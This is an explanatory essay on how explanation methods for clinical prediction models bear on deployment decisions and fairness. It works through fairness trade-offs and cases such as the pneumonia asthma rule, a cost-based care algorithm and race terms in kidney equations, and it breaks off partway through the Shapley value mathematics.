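# Explainability tools and the decision to deploy clinical AI: what explanations can and cannot show about fairness

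## Explanations, fairness and the decision to deploy a clinical model

A clinical prediction model is a program that takes data about a patient, such as vital signs, laboratory results or a scan, and estimates, for example, the chance of sepsis or of a tumour in the image. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of American acute care hospitals had predictive models in their electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% the year before.

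Many clinical models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model. Developers therefore add explanation methods, which are procedures that give people an account of why a model produced an output. The account may be a ranked list of inputs, a coloured patch on an X-ray or a paragraph of text. Hospitals, developers and regulators consult these accounts when they decide whether to put a model into use, restrict it, change it or refuse it. They make this deployment decision before the model goes live and revisit it for as long as the model runs. Often they also hope to learn whether the model is fair to patients of different races. Fairness is hard to judge from an explanation, partly because the word has several meanings that conflict with one another.

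### A ward score goes to committee

A hypothetical hospital wants to buy a deterioration score. Whenever a nurse enters new vital signs or the laboratory returns a result, the model gives the patient a number from 0 to 100 for the risk of dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours. If the number passes a threshold, an alarm calls a rapid response nurse. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes a real product of this kind, which uses 97 inputs and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The purchase goes to a committee, as it would in many real hospitals. In the survey, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI said that a dedicated committee or task force is responsible for evaluating it.

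The committee has the vendor's accuracy figures from other hospitals, usually given as an AUROC. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated higher than a randomly chosen one who did not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC from one hospital is a poor guide to performance at another. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six deterioration scores on the same patients at seven campuses of a single health system. The Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available of the AI scores, reached 0.856 at one campus and 0.727 at another. Across all seven, it scored 0.808, below the 0.829 of NEWS, a points score that a nurse can add up without a computer. eCARTv5 did best at 0.895, though the paper's lead author has a post at AgileMD, the company behind it. *From Algorithm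 to Bedside* describes an outside test of a sepsis model from the Epic record system at one academic centre, where the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations.

The committee needs to know how accurate the model is at this hospital, and what its error rates and calibration are for each group of patients. (A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% do deteriorate.) For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.831 in Black patients, 0.833 in White patients and 0.814 in American Indian or Alaska Native patients. Those figures are reassuring, but the AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients within a group. Two groups with the same AUROC can still differ in how many of their deteriorating patients score above the alarm threshold, so the committee also has to check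 each group's results at the threshold it means to use.

Churpek and colleagues warn that a model with good discrimination may still not improve outcomes, because the alarm has to prompt useful action and the deterioration has to be preventable. False alarms also take nurses away from other patients. When Edelson and colleagues set each score to catch about half of the deteriorations, only 6.3% of the Epic index's high readings came before one, compared with 9.5% for NEWS. Staff may also rely too heavily on the model and follow it when it is wrong. A silent phase, in which the model runs on live data but nobody on the ward sees its scores, can reveal some of these problems. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of sepsis prediction after surgery, recommends a silent phase to test data availability, alert burden and live accuracy.

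Last, the committee must decide who will monitor the model after deployment and what will trigger a new evaluation. *From model failure to system harm* calls for one after any material change to the model, the data or the software version. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of hospitals with predictive AI did some evaluation after go-live, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. For bias evaluation, the figures were 74% and 57%, and a fifth of respondents did not know whether their hospital evaluated for bias. A hospital could have answered yes to the bias question whether it had measured missed deteriorations by race or only glanced at a chart of important inputs.

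### What an explanation looks like

Everything on the committee's list so far comes from counting alarms, deteriorations and deaths in each group, which doesn't require knowing why the model gave a particular score. Clinicians still ask for reasons, and vendors supply them in several quite different forms.

Some models need no separate explanation. NEWS2, the version of NEWS used across NHS England, adds up points for vital signs. A patient breathing 22 times a minute gets two points, supplemental oxygen adds two more, and a heart rate of 105 adds one, for a total of five. The model is inherently interpretable because this sum explains the score. Its simplicity also has drawbacks. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, and raises many false alarms. Still, on Edelson and colleagues'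 figures, a hospital that replaced NEWS with the Epic index would have lost both interpretability and accuracy.

A model that nobody can read has to be explained afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. The most common kind is feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much credit it gets for moving the output away from a baseline. Suppose the average ward patient scores 20 and this patient scores 62. The attribution might be +18 for respiratory rate, +14 for oxygen requirement, +8 for lactate, +4 for age and −2 for blood pressure. SHAP, the best-known family of such methods, divides the credit using a formula from game theory.

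Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, trained a neural network for this ward task on 284,302 admissions and applied three post hoc methods, so their examples are realistic. For one patient, the attribution method gave unusually heavy credit to the concentration of oxygen the patient was receiving 25.8 hours after admission. That credit is relative to a baseline built from the median of 100 sampled admissions, and it would differ with another baseline.

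A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the result. In Brown and colleagues' example, a lower heart rate, a lower respiratory rate, less delivered oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure would together have taken the patient out of the top 5% of risk. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* points out that "counterfactual" means something else in the study of causes, so the term is easy to misread. The explanation describes what the model would output if the numbers in the record were different. It doesn't show that slowing the heart with a drug would make the patient safer. A rule-based explanation instead lists conditions that suffice for the result. For the same model, one rule was a lactate above 1.4 earlier in the stay, followed by a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and any oxygen beyond room air. While those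 conditions held, changes elsewhere in the record were unlikely to bring the patient below the top 5%.

For images, the explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture to which the explanation method attributes the model's output. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British academic group, shows two brain scans that a model correctly labelled as cancerous. The marked region is over the tumour on one scan and over the patient's eyeball on the other. A pattern like the eyeball, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut.

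Another approach is to show similar past cases, for example by listing the five earlier admissions most like the current one and noting that three of them ended in intensive care. A language model can also write a rationale, for instance that a rising oxygen requirement with a fast heart rate suggests early respiratory failure and warrants a senior review. *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found this kind of text everywhere in healthcare systems that chain several language-model agents together, usually as step-by-step reasoning and often with links to guidelines or literature.

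Most of these outputs are local explanations, which concern one patient, while a global explanation concerns the whole model. The report on eCARTv5 includes a global explanation, a ranking of inputs headed by the highest respiratory rate in the past 24 hours, the delivered oxygen, the lowest systolic pressure and the heart rate. With SHAP, analysts usually get a global ranking by taking the size of each input's credit, ignoring the sign, and averaging over patients. An input that shifts the score by 10 points for one patient in twenty, and by nothing for the rest, averages half a point and will sit near the bottom of the ranking. If the affected patients belong to a minority group, the ranking is unlikely to reveal how much the input changes their scores.

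These explanations also describe the model rather than the disease. CHAI gives the example of a sepsis alert that lists low blood pressure as its top factor. The attribution shows only that the model's output depended on the blood pressure reading, not that sepsis lowered the pressure, although a clinician will naturally think so and may be right. It shows even this dependence only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually drove the output, and a fluent rationale or tidy chart can be unfaithful.

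### What people want explanations for

Before deployment, the developer or the committee can check explanations for signs that the model relies on something it should not, like the eyeball. At the bedside, explanations are meant to help a nurse with nine other patients decide within seconds whether to believe an alarm. Churpek and colleagues list the opacity of their own model as a limitation for this reason. Explanations are also used for accountability. When a patient has died without an alarm, the family, an inquiry or a court will want to know why, and the clinicians who acted on the score carry the legal consequences. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanation methods in medical imaging, claims that explanations help with all three uses by exposing weak or biased models, giving clinicians confidence and making decisions open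 to audit.

One explanation method probably won't serve an auditor, a nurse and an inquiry equally well. An auditor has weeks to examine the whole model and needs explanations that are, above all, faithful to it. A nurse needs an explanation that looks different when the alarm is wrong than when it is right, and one that makes the nurse more confident in both cases doesn't help. An inquiry needs the inputs and model version from the night in question, because an explanation generated after a software update describes a different model.

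### Three definitions of fairness, and why they collide

Suppose the committee asks whether the alarm is fair to two groups of patients. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) sets out the most common definitions of fairness. Demographic parity holds if the alarm goes off for the same share of each group. Equalized odds holds if the groups have the same true positive rate (the share of deteriorating patients who get an alarm) and the same false positive rate (the share of stable patients who get one). Predictive parity holds if an alarm is equally likely to be correct in either group.

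All three seem like reasonable requirements for a fair alarm. In this example, each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 deteriorate in group A and 100 in group B. These rates are far higher than on real wards, but the round numbers keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Deteriorate | Correct alarms | False alarms | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
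| Group A | 200 | 160 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 100 | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Group B, higher threshold | 100 | 60 | 30 | 60% | 3% | 67% |

Equalized odds holds exactly because both groups have the same error rates, but more than half of the alarms in group B are false. This happens only because group B has fewer sick patients to catch and more healthy ones who can trigger false alarms. The hospital can fix this by raising the threshold for group B until 67% of its alarms are correct. Predictive parity then holds, but 20 more patients in group B deteriorate without an alarm. Demographic parity fails either way, since group A gets 240 alarms and group B gets 170 at the original threshold or 90 at the higher one. Raising group B's total to 240 alarms would not help much, because at most 100 of them (42%) could be correct.

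No cleverer threshold gets round this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties the quantities together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that deteriorates, PPV the share of alarms that are correct, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, the share of deteriorating patients whom the alarm misses. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants than for White ones, and the vendor had replied that a high score was equally likely to be right for both. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a score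 whose high ratings were equally likely to be right for both groups had to have unequal error rates of some kind.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores before anyone sets a threshold. Their conditions were calibration within each group, the same average score among the truly positive members of both groups, and the same average score among the truly negative ones. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if one of those situations is approximately true. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows a limit to this result, since a score can be calibrated while the yes-or-no classification that goes with it has equal error rates across groups. A hospital could do this with its alarm,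 but Chouldechova's equation would still apply to the alarm, so the share of correct alarms would still differ between the groups.

Someone therefore has to choose among the fairness criteria. *RISED* (2026), an evaluation framework for high-stakes decision support, treats them as expressions of different moral intuitions, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept. For medicine, Anderson and Visweswaran argue that demographic parity rarely fits, because disease rates really differ between groups. In screening, they favour equalized odds, and equal sensitivity above all, with predictive parity as a secondary check where a positive result leads to invasive follow-up. That seems right for a ward alarm too, where missing a patient's deterioration is the more serious error.

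Equalized odds depends on the recorded outcome, and "moved to intensive care" is partly a decision by staff. If they transfer patients from group B late, or not at all, some sick patients enter the data as stable, and a correct alarm for one of them counts as false. This is a form of label bias, which is unfairness that arises when the outcome a model predicts reflects need differently in different groups. A model could satisfy equalized odds on such data and still fail group B.

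Feature attributions, heat maps and written rationales do not provide any of the numbers in the table above, so anything they contribute to a judgement of fairness must be something other than a measurement of these criteria.

### Recorded race and the features that go with it

Findings about subgroup performance depend on how race was recorded and how analysts grouped the records. Recorded race, the category in a patient's hospital file, is a social classification, not a biological measurement, and hospitals collect it in various ways. In the US veterans' health system, administrative processes assign it, and self-report is only one of them, according to *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022). In Edelson and colleagues' data, the entry was "declined or unknown" for 11.6% of admissions, ranging from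 1.9% at one campus to 20.5% at another. Analysts then merge categories to get groups large enough to use. For their patients with atrial fibrillation, Anderson and Visweswaran combined 17 different entries into "non-Black", including White, Vietnamese, Samoan and "Declined".

Even when recorded race is left out of a model, the data still contain race-correlated features. In the United States, these include insurance type, postcode and some properties of medical images. Vital signs are also correlated with race, which is a problem for a ward score that relies on them. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, matched 844 Black with 844 White intensive care patients on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and trained models to distinguish the groups using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. The best model had an AUROC of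 0.74.

SHAP values pointed to the pulse oximeter, the clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and a further comparison supported this. The AUROC was 0.72 with oximeter readings among the inputs and blood pressure removed, and it fell to 0.60 when oxygen measurements from an arterial line replaced the oximeter readings. Much of the racial signal apparently comes from the device, whose readings vary with skin colour.

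### Infer, use, harm

Findings like this one address a narrower question than whether a model is biased, though people often cite them as proof that it is. Whether a model can infer race, whether it uses race or something correlated with it, and whether patients of one group are served worse as a result are three separate questions.

Velichkovska and colleagues trained models to predict race, showing that the inputs contain information about it. A model trained on the same inputs to predict deterioration may or may not use that information. How much demographic information models can extract also depends on the kind of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from other institutions, but that race predictions were weaker and transferred poorly. The race predictions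 seemed to rely on other differences between the patient populations.

A model uses race if race affects its output. If recorded race is an input, evaluators can check this directly with a counterfactual test, changing only that entry and seeing whether the score changes. If recorded race is not an input, they need to ask instead how much the score depends on features correlated with race and whether that dependence is clinically justified. Oxygen saturation, for example, is correlated with race, but any sensible deterioration score would include it.

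The harm a biased risk score does depends on how a hospital uses it. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* reviews evidence that the SOFA score, which grades organ failure, overestimates the risk of death in Black patients. On a ward, an overestimate might bring a patient extra attention. In a crisis, rationing rules can give scarce beds to the patients who seem more likely to survive, so the same overestimate could keep a patient from getting a bed.

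A model can use race without harming anyone. Suppose the ward score takes recorded race as an input and has learned that a reassuring oximeter reading is less reliable in Black patients, so it gives them a slightly higher risk score than other patients with the same reading. A counterfactual test would show that the model uses race, but the alarm would also catch more of the Black patients who are in danger. Critics could reasonably object that recorded race is a crude proxy for skin pigment, or that the hospital should buy better oximeters, but neither objection shows that the score leaves these patients worse off.

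Harm can also occur without use, and the evidence for this is less hypothetical. Valbuena and colleagues studied general-ward patients who had an arterial blood test within ten minutes of an oximeter reading of 92% or more. The blood test showed dangerously low oxygen, below 88%, in 15.6% of paired readings from White patients and 19.6% of those from Black patients. Doctors order that test for only a few patients, so these rates may not hold for a whole ward. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for age, sex, diagnoses and other illnesses.

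The effect on patients is less certain. In *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer*, a study of 748 adults with COVID-19, oximeter readings at transfer to intensive care were similar across ethnic groups, but median arterial oxygen was 94.4% in White patients, 93.0% in Black or mixed-ethnicity patients and 91.6% in Indian or Pakistani patients. This is consistent with later escalation of care for some groups. However, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found the evidence on clinical consequences too limited for firm conclusions.

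Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a rule with no access to a person's group can still be biased between groups. A ward score that uses the oximeter reading but has no race field or postcode would be an example. If a Black patient and a White patient both have a reading of 95%, the score lowers their estimated risk by the same amount, though the Black patient's true oxygen is more likely to be dangerously low. A feature attribution for either patient would list oxygen saturation with a small negative number. This would be faithful to the model and make clinical sense to the nurse reading it. The committee would find the problem only by checking missed deteriorations in Black patients or by testing the oximeters.

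## Real cases: how flawed clinical algorithms were found out

Some flaws, unlike the oximeter problem, are visible to anyone who reads the model. In a much older case, researchers changed their plans because they saw something medically absurd in a model.

### Asthma and the pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for patients who aren't very ill, safer than a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which Caruana had worked on. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input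 a fixed weight and adds up the results.

The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules, which were less accurate than the networks but which anyone could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records therefore rates asthma patients as low risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withhold the treatment that had lowered their risk.

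Nobody had found the asthma pattern inside the neural networks, but the team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked it up, the networks certainly had too. The team could have dropped asthma from the inputs or retrained the networks without the asthma patients, but it was more worried about whatever else they had learned that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues imagine that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The project rejected the networks and used logistic regression, accepting the loss of accuracy. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that the team could set to zero or make positive.

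An explanation can hardly affect a deployment decision more directly than this, though this one explained a different model from the one the team rejected. It also revealed a problem that ordinary testing would have missed. Suppose 5% of the asthma patients in the test data died, and the network gave them an average risk of 5%. The network would look well calibrated for asthma patients, because those in the test data had also been treated in intensive care. The error would appear only once the hospital began to act on the predictions.

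For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained a newer kind of readable model on it. The model has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, which a doctor can view as a graph, and each fᵢⱼ is a small heat map for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The model adds these terms in log odds, so for a patient who starts at a 10% risk, a term worth +1 raises the risk to about 23%. On this dataset the model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843), so it was readable without being less accurate than either.

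Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the reason is the same as for asthma, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the original project had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain, even though they had readable models and were by then alert to this kind of mistake. Making a model readable doesn't guarantee that people will notice all its flaws.

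The heart rate graph was also odd. The rate was entered as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates were all entered as zero. A hospital that records actual normal rates would give the model values in a range missing from its training data. This is useful to know before deployment, and accuracy figures from the original data would not reveal it.

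A post hoc method such as SHAP would probably have revealed the asthma problem in the neural network, if its attributions were faithful. Asthma would have had a negative value, and a clinician who saw that would have asked why. But the clinician still has to know that the sign is wrong, and working out the reason takes someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma.

Repairing the model is also harder than it sounds. If hospitals nearly always admitted pneumonia patients with asthma, their records can't show how many would have died at home, so anyone who edits the asthma term has to rely on medical judgement. Dropping asthma and retraining might only move the pattern to a related input in the dataset, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves change when developers add or remove correlated inputs.

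### Cost in place of need

The asthma pattern was easy to recognise as a flaw because it contradicted basic medical knowledge. Another well-known model was unfair to Black patients even though its inputs and their effects would have agreed with what doctors know.

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse to call. Commercial algorithms rank patients to help decide who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one that did not take race as an input. Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author, told a journalist that health systems apply algorithms of this type to more than 100 million people (Chakradhar, 2019, *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*).

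The researchers had the scores the product had given to real patients, the objective it had been built to predict, and records of what happened to the patients afterwards. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this access as a rare opportunity. The researchers compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were. If the score measured need for care, the two groups should have been equally ill.

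Chicago Booth, the business school where Mullainathan worked, reports that among patients at the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had on average 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Patients at or above that percentile were automatically identified for the programme, while those from the 55th to the 96th were flagged for possible enrolment, depending on what their doctor said. Some Black patients therefore missed automatic selection although they were sicker than White patients who received it.

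The cause was that the algorithm predicted how much a patient's health care would cost, and health systems treated a high expected cost as a sign of high need. It predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. According to the researchers, Black patients receive less treatment, and the reasons may include communication, trust and bias.

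An invented example shows how this happens even when the model neither receives nor infers race. A White patient and a Black patient each have five chronic conditions. Last year the White patient's care cost $10,000, or $2,000 per condition. The Black patient saw doctors less often, and their care cost $8,000, or $1,600 per condition. If spending stays the same, a model that predicts next year's cost from last year's predicts both patients' costs exactly. With a cut-off at $9,000, only the White patient gets the nurse. At these costs per condition, a Black patient needs six conditions to qualify, while a White patient needs five.

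Past spending would top a ranking of such a model's most important inputs. A fuller ranking might include hospital admissions, emergency visits, diabetes and heart failure, all of which would raise the score. A clinician would expect these inputs, because patients who were expensive and often in hospital last year usually do need more help this year. The ranking would correctly identify what drives the score, but the score predicts cost, and no ordering of the inputs would reveal the mistake of treating cost as need.

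The algorithm would have passed other checks as well. A counterfactual test could not have changed the patient's race, because race was not an input. A calibration check by race against cost, the outcome the developers had chosen, would have shown no problem, because actual costs matched predicted costs in both groups. Hospitals that measure subgroup performance against the vendor's own target could therefore miss this form of label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the score with patients' health.

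The best clue available to a purchaser would have been a line in the documentation saying that the algorithm predicts cost, but even that might not have revealed the bias. Mullainathan told Chakradhar that the direction of the bias wasn't obvious beforehand. If the health system serves Black patients badly, one would expect them to be sicker, so a score for sickness should flag more of them. The researchers also considered cost a reasonable choice on some level because it is strongly correlated with health needs.

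Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients automatically identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is an estimate of who would be selected if Black and White patients with equal scores were equally ill, not a result from running a new algorithm in hospitals.

The researchers also tried changing what the algorithm predicted. After confirming the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients, the manufacturer worked with them on a replacement that combined predicted cost with predicted health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. Chakradhar reports that the original algorithm had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and that the retrained version cut this to fewer than 8,000, a reduction of 84%. Mullainathan said the new version kept almost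 all of the original's efficiency.

A count of chronic conditions has some of the same weakness as cost, because a patient who never sees a doctor is never diagnosed. But if Black patients are underdiagnosed, the true gap in illness was larger than the one the researchers measured. The abstract also mentions signs of uncontrolled illness, which are harder to explain by how often a patient visits a clinic.

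### Formulas with a box for race

In some clinical tools, the user enters the patient's race and the result changes with it, so nobody has to search for race. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) is named after the question that doctors and laboratories had to answer when they used the standard equation for kidney function.

Doctors usually estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a low number means poor function. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that until 2021 the calculation inflated the number for Black patients by around 16% to 21%.

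A kidney specialist told HCPLive (2026) that the adjustment came from studies which found that people who identified as Black had higher blood creatinine levels. The usual rationale was that muscle produces creatinine and that Black patients have more muscle, a presumption described in Children's Hospital Association's *Eliminating Race-Based Medicine* (2024). On that view, a high creatinine level was less worrying in a Black patient, so the equation should give a healthier result.

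In the United States, a patient with failing kidneys can generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant once eGFR falls to 20. If a White patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and blood result, both might have an eGFR of 18 before any adjustment. The White patient qualifies, but a 16% increase raises the Black patient's eGFR to 20.9, which is too high. Waiting time counts towards priority, so the delay can still lower the Black patient's priority years later.

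SHAP could have added nothing here, because it would have shown a positive attribution for race, which was already visible in the kidney equation. The race term still lasted for years, I think partly because it came with a physiological story that many doctors accepted, so people could read it and find it reasonable. The asthma rule, by contrast, clashed with medical belief, so people who read it objected.

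The dispute was over whether race belonged in the equation. In favour of including it, researchers had observed the difference in creatinine, and ignoring that difference could make the estimate less accurate. But recorded race is a poor measure of a person's muscle, and the error harmed patients whose serious kidney disease the estimate could miss. A 2024 international guideline, quoted in Pharmacy Times (2026), rejects race as a variable in eGFR equations because race is a social construct.

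UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in small children, had a race term that affected a different decision, whether to collect urine by catheter. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to an emergency department have such an infection. They can't provide a urine sample on demand, so the doctor may have to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes the first version, from 2018, as a logistic regression with five yes-or-no inputs: age under 12 months, sex and circumcision, race (Black or not), fever above 39°C, and whether the fever had another apparent source. *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for this version.

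Paediatric guidelines already used race in a similar way. The American Academy of Pediatrics' 2011 guideline treated White girls and non-Black boys as at higher risk of urinary tract infection. Suppose a department collects urine by catheter when the estimated risk is above 2%, and a race term lowers a Black child's estimate from 3% to 1.5%. The child avoids an uncomfortable procedure, but doctors may miss an infection that can scar the kidneys or spread to the blood.

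Anderson and Visweswaran write that an observed association between race and infection led to the race term, and that later analysis found the term encoded racial bias and perpetuated disparities in treatment. The term's weight in the formula shows how much race changes the estimate, but not whether the association came from a physiological difference between children, from doctors' choices about whom to test, or from something else that differed between the groups. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* argues that current evidence does not support a physiological difference in resistance to infection.

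UTICalc's developers later removed race as an input. They had clinical information to use instead, because the Pittsburgh hospital data behind the calculator also recorded previous urinary infections and how long the fever had lasted, neither of which was in the first version.

### What happened when race came out

*The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools, but the change is far from complete. The Markup lists 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025, along with five kinds of laboratory result and guidance on 15 medications. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports uneven adoption across health systems even of the race-free kidney equation, which dates from 2021. A New York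 City coalition prioritised three algorithms, and the city's evaluation of the coalition's work from 2021 to 2023 reports that seven health systems removed race from one of them.

The best evidence on how removing the race adjustment affected patients comes from kidney transplants. In 2023 the national transplant network required centres to review their waiting lists and restore waiting time to Black candidates whom the old kidney function equations had delayed. Khazanchi and colleagues (2026) analysed records of more than 181,000 adults, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. By June 2025, over 21,000 candidates had received extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates.

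Local figures suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from four tools, and AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant waiting list after the kidney equation changed. Of these, 63 received a transplant during 2023, according to DELCO Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Some of the 63 would presumably have received one anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

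Because there are too few donor kidneys, moving one candidate up the list makes someone else wait longer. The additional transplants for Black candidates are therefore largely a change in who receives a kidney and when, though that is no reason to leave an unjust delay in place.

In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations urged hospitals to use race-free eGFR for medication decisions too. A lower eGFR can lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, or to avoid the drug. This protects patients whose kidneys are weak but undertreats those whose kidneys work better than estimated. If average creatinine differs, for whatever reason, between two groups with the same true kidney function, a single equation fitted to both will tend to underestimate kidney function in one and overestimate it in the other. Measuring a second blood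 marker, cystatin C, may help, and Pharmacy Times describes equations that combine creatinine and cystatin C as promising where doctors need more precision.

The race term in the older American heart disease risk calculator had the opposite effect. It gave Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with otherwise equivalent risk factors, and KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that this may have led doctors to prescribe them statins disproportionately. The calculator's race-free replacement, PREVENT, became the rule in March 2026, according to Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece by a doctor who welcomes the change. Removing the race term could spare some Black patients an unnecessary drug and deprive others of a useful one. Which effect is larger depends on how accurate the old scores were,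 and we can't tell that just from seeing race in the formula.

### The flaws that nobody found

These cases are well known because someone found a problem. The list omits any model that harmed patients unnoticed while its explanation looked fine, and any that a committee inspected and rightly approved. The cases therefore can't show how common such flaws are or what share of them an explanation would catch. They do show that inspecting a model can expose a danger that accuracy tests miss, as in the asthma case, and that a model can be unfair even when its important inputs all look sensible, as in the cost case.

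The record also leaves out false leads. In the 2015 pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that the second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients or be an artefact of the model. A reviewer who deleted every surprising pattern would probably remove some real ones. To find out how often explanations lead people to the right answer, researchers need models with known flaws, and the surest way to get one is to add the flaw deliberately.

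## Feature attribution and fairness: the mathematics and the arguments

The simplest model with a known flaw fits on one line, and its attributions can be calculated by hand. Models this small show exactly what the number beside race in a SHAP chart means, but not how often explanations mislead people in practice. The number's meaning depends on a setting the chart may not mention.

### How the formula divides credit

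The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up that day. Each employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins a group already at work. SHAP treats a patient's features as the employees and the model's output as the profit. The credit for feature i is

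φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|D| − |S| − 1)! / |D|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here D is the set of all features, S is any group of them that leaves out i, and |D| and |S| are the number of features in each. The sum (Σ) runs over every possible S, including the empty group. v(S) is the model's expected output given only the patient's values for the features in S. S ∪ {i} is S with i added, so the last bracket is the change in expected output from adding i. The factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1) weight each group by the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the formula gives half the change from adding i first plus half the change from adding it second. The credits always add up to the model's output for the patient minus its average output.

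A score with 97 inputs, like eCARTv5, has about 1.6 × 10²⁹ groups of features, which would take too long to compute, so software either samples some of them or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. Determining v(S) is a harder problem, because a model can't produce a score from a partial record and the software needs some way to fill in the missing values.

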